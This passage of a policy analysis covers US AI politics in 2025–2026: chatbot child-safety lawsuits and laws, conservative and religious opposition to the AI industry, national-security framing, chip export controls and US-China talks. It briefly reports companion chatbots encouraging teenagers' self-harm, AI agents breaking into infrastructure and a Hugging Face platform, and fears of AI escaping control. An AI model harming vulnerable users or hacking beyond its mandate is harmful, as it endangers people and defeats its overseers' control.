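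The companies moved faster than Congress. OpenAI listed safeguards it hoped to improve on the day the Raines sued. On the day of the hearing, it said it was building a system to estimate users' ages so that teenagers would get a more restricted ChatGPT. It introduced parental controls within weeks. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

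The timing suggests that the families' pressure worked, and Thubron attributes several of OpenAI's changes to the lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission had also added pressure by opening an inquiry into companion chatbots a few days before the hearing. Companies can reverse voluntary changes, and OpenAI relaxed some of its restrictions on discussing mental health about a month after introducing them. In May 2026 it added a feature that lets ChatGPT contact someone on behalf of an adult user who reports suicidal intentions, if the user has already consented, according to Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*.

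### California: a law, a veto and a bargain

On 13 October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. Operators must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine and have a procedure for responding when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. Someone harmed by a violation can sue.

Hours later Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that Common Sense Media had sponsored. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media titled its response *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*.

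Common Sense Media then tried to bypass the governor with a ballot initiative that would have banned some AI systems for children. OpenAI proposed its own initiative, which mostly repeated existing law. If voters had approved both, the one with more votes would have prevailed (CalMatters, 2026). Each side therefore faced an expensive campaign that it might lose.

On 9 January 2026 they merged the two initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a proposed amendment to the state constitution. It would have required companies to use age-assurance technology, let parents control their children's use of AI, and banned advertising aimed at children. It would also have barred chatbots from fostering emotional dependency in children or simulating romance with them. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the nation.

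Two other child-safety groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, said the measure would shield technology companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. They also had good reason to be wary of putting the rules in the constitution, because legislators cannot ordinarily amend it on their own if a rule proves too weak. In the bargain's defence, a veto had just wiped out a year of Common Sense Media's work, and OpenAI had accepted limits that went beyond existing law.

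The legislature acted before any public vote. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, "Adam's Law", which requires companies that run companion chatbots to assess the risks to children every year, commission independent child-safety audits and have crisis procedures. They must also tell parents when a child turns off safety settings. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes the audit requirement as the first in the country. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly supported the law on the day of the signing.

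OpenAI fought AB 1064 but supports SB 1119. The change may reflect a year of lawsuits, but the two also make different demands. A company can comply with SB 1119 by conducting audits, writing procedures and notifying parents. AB 1064 would have required it to guarantee how a chatbot behaves, which is hard to do with a language model. Companies are also lobbying over which products such laws cover. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google has helped write chatbot bills in several states while seeking exemptions for some of its main products.

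### The GUARD Act

In October 2025, six weeks after the hearing, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. The bill would ban companion chatbots for under-18s and require companies to verify users' ages. It would also make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that engage them in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm.

On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0, with bereaved parents in the room. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* credited the families' testimony, and Hawley said the vote had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". But the committee had first narrowed the bill. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), the amended version requires age checks only for companion chatbots, not for AI systems in general, and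 drops a requirement to remind users every 30 minutes that they are talking to a machine. It also makes charges harder to bring than under the first draft, which had made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversation with minors. But it raises the maximum criminal fine to $250,000 per offence.

The main objection from outside the industry is that a company cannot keep children out without checking everyone's age. Adults would have to show ID or let the company use information already held by a bank or app store. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, acknowledges that the amended bill is narrower but says it still threatens privacy and free expression, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*.

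Congress had passed no law on children's use of chatbots by November 2026, CBN News noted. The GUARD Act was competing with other proposals, including one from Ted Cruz based on parent-managed family accounts. The House had passed its own package in June, and the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four rival bills in August. If the GUARD Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the bill could still pass because it has sponsors in both parties.

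### Why legislators listen to parents

Garcia and the Raines tell legislators about something that has already happened, and they have the chat logs, whereas a legislator who hears Geoffrey Hinton has to decide whether to trust a forecast. Matthew Raine told senators what it was like to read six months of his son's messages. Orlins, a public defender, argues that words such as "alignment", "frontier" and "existential" have made the debate so abstract that people forget what an unsafe product does to someone.

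Many legislators are parents. Maria Raine brought a photograph of her son to the signing of Adam's Law, where politicians from both parties talked about their own families. "This is all personal," said Newsom, who has four children. Several politicians had taken their children out of school to attend, and some spoke through tears, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026).

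It is also embarrassing to vote against a grieving mother while she watches. Two of the 22 senators who approved the GUARD Act, Alex Padilla and Cruz, said that it needed more work. That embarrassment may be why the families did well in committee and much less well afterwards. A bill needs time on the Senate floor and a text that both chambers will accept, and legislators can deny it either one without voting against the parents, as happened with KOSA.

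Testimony of this kind is weak evidence of how common a harm is or whether a law would prevent it. Nobody cross-examines a bereaved parent at a hearing. Most of the families are also suing, so they have a financial interest in the companies being found at fault, although that does not make their accounts untrue. A teenager whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help is unlikely to be called as a witness, so legislators hear much more about the harm chatbots do than about any good.

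The focus on children leaves out adults. Several of the people whose families are suing OpenAI were in their twenties, so the GUARD Act's ban on companion chatbots would not have covered them.

It also leaves out nearly all catastrophic risk. No bereaved families can testify about an engineered pandemic that has not happened, or about an AI system that escapes its developer's control, so Encode, which does work on such risks, has no witness to them comparable to Garcia or the Raines. Adam's Law requires audits of what a chatbot may do to a child, but not checks on whether the model behind it could help to build a weapon, or on what the company does with more capable models that it has not released. Politicians can easily separate child safety from catastrophic risk. One compromise in the fight over the 2025 moratorium would have spared child-safety laws while blocking most other state rules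 on AI.

The lawsuits might do more than the child-safety laws to reduce other risks. If the California courts decide that ChatGPT is a product, people harmed in different ways could use the same argument, and developers would have a financial reason to look for dangerous defects before release. But the threat of having to pay compensation cannot deter a company from causing a catastrophe so large that the company would not survive to pay for it.

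## Why did populist and religious conservatives take up the cause?

AI safety advocates worry mainly about misuse and loss of control. Most populist and religious conservatives who oppose the AI industry also fear what will happen if its products work as intended, because they object to machines replacing workers, spouses or teachers. Both camps can support the same limits on AI companies, but a superintelligence that always obeyed its owners would still appal most of these conservatives.

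### Transhumanism

Joe Allen was a concert rigger before he became a technology writer and then an editor at War Room, the online show hosted by Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. His main target is transhumanism, the belief that people can use technology to overcome human limits. He argues against it at length in his 2023 book *Dark Aeon*, for which Bannon wrote the foreword. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen considers transhumanism all too common among the Silicon Valley leaders behind the AI boom. He thinks it should worry Christians because it implies that human inventions can supersede God's creation.

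Allen told Transformer that the "doomers" never convinced him that AI would bring collective ruin, but that he found their warnings, even if exaggerated, compelling enough to build a social movement on. So he interviewed Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, about extinction. He also helped the Center for AI Safety plan a group called Humans First, but left when Humans First became openly conservative.

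The alliance is fragile, because Allen's argument also applies to some of AI safety's founders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. A War Room listener who takes Allen seriously has reason to distrust Bostrom as well as Sam Altman. Bannon has been willing to share the cause with the left. *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* (Hale, 2026) reported that both men were calling for more oversight of AI in September 2026.

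### Censorship and the power of Big Tech

Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Many conservatives concluded that a few companies could shut even a president out of public debate, and they expect AI to give the same companies more control over what people read and believe. Mike Benz, a former State Department official who campaigns against online censorship, spoke about AI censorship at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025.

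This suspicion overlaps with a concern in AI safety that whoever controls the most capable systems could use them to take power. But the two groups may want opposite remedies. People who fear political bias want models to refuse fewer requests, while those who fear engineered pandemics want them to refuse more. People worried about bias may also see a government office that must approve models before release as a board of censors. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of "woke" bias, which addressed the conservative complaint but not dangerous capabilities.

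### Work and wages

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the most prominent Republican to argue that AI threatens workers. He spoke about AI and unemployment at the same conference, and two months later he and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI.

Many conservatives value a job for more than its wage. Some technology executives propose that if AI takes over most work, governments should pay everyone an income from the proceeds. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who also spoke at the conference, thinks this would make things worse because husbands would no longer be breadwinners, every child would depend on the state, and family members would lose the need for one another that helps hold families together. Economists often reply that earlier technologies created new jobs to replace the old ones, but Miller answers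 that an AI able to do anything a person can do would also learn the new jobs faster than people could.

That answer assumes a level of ability that AI has not reached, especially in physical work. If AI does reach it, Miller's fear becomes hard to separate from existential risk, because people whose labour nobody needs could permanently lose their political power.

Hawley has also addressed catastrophic risk directly, introducing a bill with Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 that would make developers of advanced AI put their systems through a federal testing programme for dangers such as loss of control. But his recent bills have more to do with household costs. The GRID Act, which he and Blumenthal introduced in February 2026, would require data centres to have their own power source so that they don't raise other customers' bills, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies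 in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

### Marriage and children

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage, worries that people will substitute AI for human relationships. In its 2024 survey with the polling firm YouGov, a quarter of adults under 40 thought AI could replace real-life romance. Only 1% said they had an AI friend, so the institute was warning mostly about the future. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has focused on protecting children. She wrote the Kids Online Safety Act with Blumenthal and later voted against the moratorium on state AI laws.

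Like AI safety advocates, these conservatives want developers held responsible for how they design their products. But a chatbot doesn't need to be very capable to keep a lonely teenager away from friends, so rules written for companion apps may not apply to frontier AI. No safety test would satisfy someone who thinks people should not have artificial girlfriends.

### Human dignity and creation

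Evangelicals took a position on AI well before ChatGPT. In 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published a statement of principles signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. It started from the belief that God made human beings in his image and that no machine can share their worth. The signatories expected AI to surpass many human abilities but said they did not fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan. A believer who takes that literally has a reason to reject forecasts of human extinction.

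Other evangelicals have taken positions closer to those of AI safety advocates. In May 2025 two pastors with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him in favour of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but against building autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knows how to control. The Future of Life Institute drew almost the same distinction in its statement on superintelligence five months later.

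Pope Leo XIV makes the fullest religious argument in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's letter on the treatment of workers in the industrial revolution. Leo XIV reasons that God gave people their dignity whatever their abilities, so a machine that outperforms them does not lessen their worth. He sees a danger that a society obsessed with performance will forget this and treat weaker people as dispensable. *Leo's First Encyclical*, published by Where Peter Is, highlights his warning against seeing oneself as "a project to be optimized".

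AI safety advocates would welcome several of Leo's demands. He wants independent audits, and he defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" as responsible care for humanity, according to OSV News' *Magnifica Humanitas*. He also asks governments and companies to "disarm" AI, by which he means they should stop treating it as a military and economic race. RNS's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped present the text and asked religious communities to push AI development in a better direction.

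But Leo's case does not depend on a forecast of catastrophe, and he rejects a simple yes or no to the technology. He is just as concerned about poorly paid data labellers and children who mine minerals for computer hardware. He is also sceptical of a central aim of AI safety research, giving AI systems good values. He writes that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral. Longtermists reason from the number of lives at stake, whereas Leo starts from the idea that each person has a worth that does not depend on numbers.

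Leo offers religious Republicans a reason to restrain AI that is independent of EA. He is not a populist conservative, though, and his attacks on profit and autonomous weapons put him at odds with much of the American right.

### Taking the message to the right

Some AI safety advocates sought conservative allies. Miller, a conservative who has spent years in EA's discussions of AI, went to the National Conservatism Conference to persuade its roughly 1,200 registered attendees, many of them Trump administration staff. He told them that superintelligence would ruin five things they cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived, because people often found extinction too speculative or distant. He then asked for a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development and a campaign to shame anyone who tried to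 build it.

Miller drew objections from his rationalist allies when he described them, AI developers, venture capitalists and "effective accelerationists" (who want to build AI as fast as possible) as sharing a faith in superintelligence as prophet, saviour and god. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, argued with him there. Miller's description may suit some engineers, but it is unfair to the rationalists around Yudkowsky, who have spent two decades warning against superintelligence. Conservatives who believed Miller would have less reason to listen to the researchers who first made the argument about extinction that he now makes.

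Miller's critics also disputed his claim that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think doom is. When a sceptic pointed out that many well-informed engineers disagree, Miller narrowed the claim to people who know about AI risk and safety. But people who are already worried are more likely to study those subjects, so the narrower claim is weak evidence about who is right.

Brendan Steinhauser plays a similar role but relies less on theology. He organised for the Tea Party, the anti-tax movement that shook up the Republican Party after 2009, and managed Senator John Cornyn's 2014 campaign. He now heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI. His contacts may matter as much as his arguments. When staff at the Center for AI Safety were looking for someone to lead Humans First's conservative wing, he recommended the Tea Party veteran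 Amy Kremer.

In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Steinhauser told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for people's dread of losing their jobs to AI. That may be true of some voters, but others just don't want a noisy building next door or a higher electricity bill, and they could lose interest if the developer moves the project elsewhere.

### The conservative case against restraint

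Many Republicans think all of this is a mistake. The best-known are technology investors, such as Marc Andreessen, and David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the advisers who shaped Trump's early AI policy. Sacks moved to a lesser advisory role in 2026, and Krishnan left. Free-market Republicans also support these critics, since they see the state as a greater danger than a company that customers can leave.

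One of their arguments is that regulation protects big companies. If a law requires costly tests and audits, the richest laboratories can afford them and new competitors can't. Economists call this regulatory capture when the dominant companies help to write the rules. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, reports that Sacks was still warning about it the day after the election. Deborah Raji, who wanted more regulation, had raised the same concern about licensing in 2023, so the worry is not only a pretext. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as California did with SB 53.

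Sacks has also tried to address the populists' grievances individually. In December 2025 he responded to conservatives who opposed a federal override of state AI laws by discussing what he called the four Cs: child safety, communities, creators and censorship. He did not include catastrophic risk, so an administration could satisfy all four complaints without requiring any safety testing of frontier models.

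The argument that most influences Trump is competition with China. The economist Daniel Lacalle gives a detailed version in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (2026). He argues that China struggles to get advanced chips because of American export controls, whereas the United States struggles with electricity and politics. In his view, a moratorium on data centres would worsen the American problems while China kept building. He says a 100-megawatt data centre takes under 12 months to complete in China and about 24 in the United States.

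Lacalle concedes that the United States is well ahead, with 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 compared with China's 10%, but says the speed of new building matters more than the existing lead. By his own figures, though, the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The United States could probably stay ahead despite a short delay. An open-ended ban is harder to defend, especially if China did not agree to one.

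Conservatives in this dispute disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Arriving second could be disastrous if the country that builds it can control it, but winning the race is worthless if nobody can, which is why Miller compares the race to two drivers speeding off a cliff. He thinks Chinese leaders could come to agree, and that neither side would then have any reason to cheat. That is optimistic, because a government that believed it could control a superintelligence would still be tempted to build one in secret.

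Republican voters are also divided. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* describes an AP-NORC poll in which about half of Republicans and about three-quarters of Democrats said AI is developing too fast. Majorities in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, but Republicans attach more importance to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China.

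### The argument after the midterms

Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), from the pro-Democratic outlet American Journal News, counted 44 House seats and nine Senate seats that had changed hands by 19 November. Conservatives who had opposed the party's alliance with technology companies blamed that alliance for some of the losses. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told McHugh and colleagues that Americans "reject the alliance of Big AI and Big Government". Steinhauser wanted the party to send the technology executives back to Silicon Valley and keep its distance from Elon Musk and Sacks, according to Al Bayan's Arabic version of a Financial Times report. The far-right influencer Laura Loomer expected the executives to leave on their own and return to supporting the left.

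The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that supports AI regulation, made the electoral argument in a memo. Its leader, Virginia Republican Janet Kelly, says voters expect very fast action. The memo cites real polling figures, but they support its argument less strongly than they appear to.

The memo cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said data centres were important to their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% called them "crucial" and 33% a "major" factor. Voters could say this about several issues, and they were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. Anger about data centres may have swayed independents or kept some Republicans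 at home, but the exit polls don't show that it led many Republicans to vote for Democrats.

The memo also says that the share of Americans concerned about AI rose from 7% to 21%. Those figures come from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research. They are the shares of people who, in December 2025 and October 2026, included AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. By comparison, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. Concern about AI is much more widespread than the memo implies. In the October survey, 75% were worried about criminals and other bad actors using AI for things like cyberattacks.

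Democrats lead Republicans 32% to 23% on whom voters trust to handle AI. But Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) finds that 44% trust neither party or are unsure, compared with 20% for immigration. Republicans could still win over many of those people. Their own voters would probably accept this, since 61% of Republicans want more regulation of AI. But 54% also view AI favourably, so campaigning against the technology itself would be riskier for a Republican than campaigning for rules.

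Some candidates who changed sides late still lost. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had courted data centres before he stopped issuing permits for them in 2026. His opponent told voters that the pause was "in name only", and Abbott lost. Mike Rogers, who backed a moratorium on data centres, lost the Senate race in Michigan.

Republicans have since offered different remedies. On 11 November Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a national moratorium on data centres (Merino, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*, 2026). His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guarantees that electricity rates won't rise (VoteWiser, *Josh Hawley*). Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a similar freeze, but would keep it until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who may run for president again, has also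 moved away from Trump's position (Associated Press, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*, 2026).

In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, urges the party to take the less confrontational step of writing into law the voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September. This may do more about catastrophic risk than Hawley's moratorium, because the accord covers companies' internal controls and outside audits, whereas Hawley would let construction resume as soon as electricity customers were protected.

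## What do national-security voices add?

National-security advocates present AI risk as a threat to the country from rival governments, terrorists or AI systems that nobody controls. This gives politicians who distrust talk of AI ethics a reason to support testing and other controls. But the advocates have made the most progress on keeping advanced chips out of China, a policy that puts no safety duties on American developers. Their warnings about China also help opponents who want the United States to build AI faster.

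### Who they are and who pays them

Retired officers and former officials have national-security credentials that AI researchers lack. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, works on China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank funded by members, companies and foundations.

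Some serving officials are worried too. In a survey described by DiMolfetta (2026), dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department, though a few dozen people can't represent the whole security establishment.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, takes the case to Congress. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who held senior civilian posts in the Army and the Pentagon under Barack Obama. ARI lists "maintaining America's lead" among its ten principles. It also names its donors, though US law does not require it to. They include Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network (which gave Encode its first money) and Carson himself. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General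 Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years from its programme on risks from advanced AI. ARI says it operates independently of its donors. It still has a clear funding tie to EA, though Carson made his name in Congress and the Pentagon. His election group, Public First Action, keeps its donors anonymous, which Transformer criticised in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

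The think tanks vary in how much they rely on funding linked to effective altruism. RAND and CSET both took large Open Philanthropy grants. The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, has taken Open Philanthropy money for its AI work but is also funded by defence contractors. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, funds the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to win its technological competition with China.

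EA-funded research does not always support its funders' worries about AI. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which teams planned a fictional biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Expert reviewers found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The experiment used chatbots from 2023, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

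### How the security frame works

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety", a word it associated with overregulation. The centre kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Officials who disliked the word "safety" could still accept this testing as security work.

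The national-security frame also changes how much evidence politicians expect. Regulators normally look for documented harm before they restrict a product, whereas defence planners prepare for attacks that may never come. A committee that oversees the armed forces may therefore find a 10% chance of disaster intolerable, even if a consumer-protection committee might consider it speculative.

Security agencies also know things that companies don't. An AI developer can't fully check whether its model reveals nuclear-weapons secrets, because the correct answers are classified. The Energy Department, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, has people who can do that check.

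Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill for federal testing of advanced AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, opens with a list of risks that starts with national security, followed by public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labour markets. In September 2026 the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they wrote that break-ins by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to the country's cyber infrastructure.

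People can accept that argument without believing that AI threatens human extinction. Hawley told a hearing on 30 September that he did not know whether AI was an existential threat, as MeriTalk reported in *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Democrats also present AI as a national-security issue. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, promised legislation on the risks AI poses to "our national security, workers, and consumers", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

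One drawback is secrecy. When intelligence agencies test a model, the public may never learn whether it failed or what the developer changed. Framing AI safety as a national-security issue also leaves little attention for concerns such as racial bias, the issue Encode started with.

### What they ask for

Advocates of the security approach mainly want to restrict China's access to chips and to have the government test frontier models. The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026. The status of the three chip bills comes from Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes the voluntary screening, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier and Kill Switch bills.

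| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Leaders agreed to add it to the annual defence bill; not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Same |
| Match Act | Tighten limits on selling China the machines that make chips | Same |
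| Commerce Department rule on remote access | Restrict Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres | Interim rule issued on 16 November |
| Screening by intelligence agencies | Check frontier models before release | Operating, but voluntary |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Make testing by the Energy Department compulsory | In committee since September 2025 |
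| Frontier Act | Require audits and let the government suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Not passed; one of its two authors is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers keep a way to shut down advanced systems | Introduced in July 2026; not passed |

### Chips

Export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the specialised chips used to train frontier models. The AI safety argument for the controls is that a longer American lead gives American developers time to test their models without falling behind. But none of the chip bills would stop developers from using that time to make their models more powerful instead.

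The controls weakened before Congress tried to strengthen them. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on chips before they went to China. That December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Over the next six months officials approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

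In a hypothetical scenario by Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive resigns in November 2026 over a national-security scandal. The board reinstates him 11 days later, after Trump lobbies its members, and his return adds momentum to the push for chip controls. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gives the last approval that the three chip bills need to go into the defence package.

The bills had been in progress for months, so their supporters were ready when the scandal over a suspected spy broke. Still, the scandal probably did more to persuade the last doubters than any argument about losing control of AI.

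Industry also won some changes. Lawmakers softened the Match Act so that ASML, the Dutch supplier of chipmaking machines, can ask for permission to service restricted equipment in China instead of facing a ban. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Yet shortly before the 3 December hearing, Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud companies to use software that can track its chips' location.

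### Testing

The Risk Evaluation Act would replace voluntary screening with a legal duty. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most powerful systems. Developers would have to take part and might have to hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Fines would start at $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The department would also send Congress a detailed recommendation each year on how to oversee advanced AI.

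Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding. The Energy Department could therefore receive the secrets of every leading AI company and have too few people to study them. The review also calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, because companies would face penalties for withholding information, and predicts that active regulation would follow. Opponents of regulation will see that as a reason to reject the bill, but Hawley and Blumenthal could reasonably answer that Congress needs the information before it can write good rules.

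Talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar looked more promising for a while. They discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the draft would also have blocked states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. The Risk Evaluation Act and the GUARD Act will both lapse if they do not pass before it begins.

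### Why fear of China can defeat a slowdown

During the talks, Thune said Congress could deal with the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". Quick tests before release might meet that condition, but a deliberate slowdown almost certainly would not. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats American primacy in technology as essential to security, it can oppose any slowing of AI as strategically dangerous. ARI has partly accepted that premise by making America's lead one of its principles.

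Concern for American leadership can make it difficult to win Washington's support for slowing AI development. In a July 2026 letter, AI company employees asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier", according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

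If the United States were a year ahead of China, someone worried about losing control of AI might want to spend six months of that lead on safety work, while someone worried about China would want to keep all twelve. Chip controls make the first choice easier by lengthening the lead, but they don't give the second person a reason to spend any of it. That person would have to believe that an American system could endanger Americans even if China never caught up. The break-in at Hugging Face is useful evidence for this, because an American company's agents attacked an American platform.

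Hawley makes that kind of argument. In October he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend federal hacking law to AI agents. Developers could face criminal charges if they had reason to know an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The bill addresses AI as a security threat, but the argument for it does not depend on beating China.

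### Could an agreement with China solve the problem?

The usual reply to the race argument is that a country can limit itself safely if it can check that its rival is doing the same. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard* published before the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, called for a binding accord in the spirit of the Cold War nuclear treaties. It proposed strict containment of AI that improves itself, joint early warning of AI-driven cyber and biological threats, and independent audits before release.

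Checking compliance with such an accord would be harder than counting missiles. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. Location tracking like that in the Chip Security Act could help inspectors count chips, but China probably wouldn't trust a system that the United States designed to keep chips away from it. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for, and each government would worry about the other stealing its secrets.

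Trump and Xi agreed to something far more modest. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which match closely except that Beijing says "AI". Neither description includes inspections or limits on development, so the dialogue does not yet answer the argument for racing. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire thinks even these limited results may be close to the most the current relationship will allow. He still sees some value in the talks because they could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

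On 10 November, before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could make a later agreement easier to verify, since each government would understand the other's test results.

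The incident channel may matter sooner because it depends on domestic incident reporting. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system for its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. California already requires such reports under SB 53, but they go to the state. A president who wants a working hotline to Beijing therefore has a security reason to support federal incident reporting, which AI safety advocates have long wanted. Trump has given a new Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI. Its remit reportedly includes incident reporting, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort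 defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026).

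## Are the new groups independent of effective altruist money and staff?

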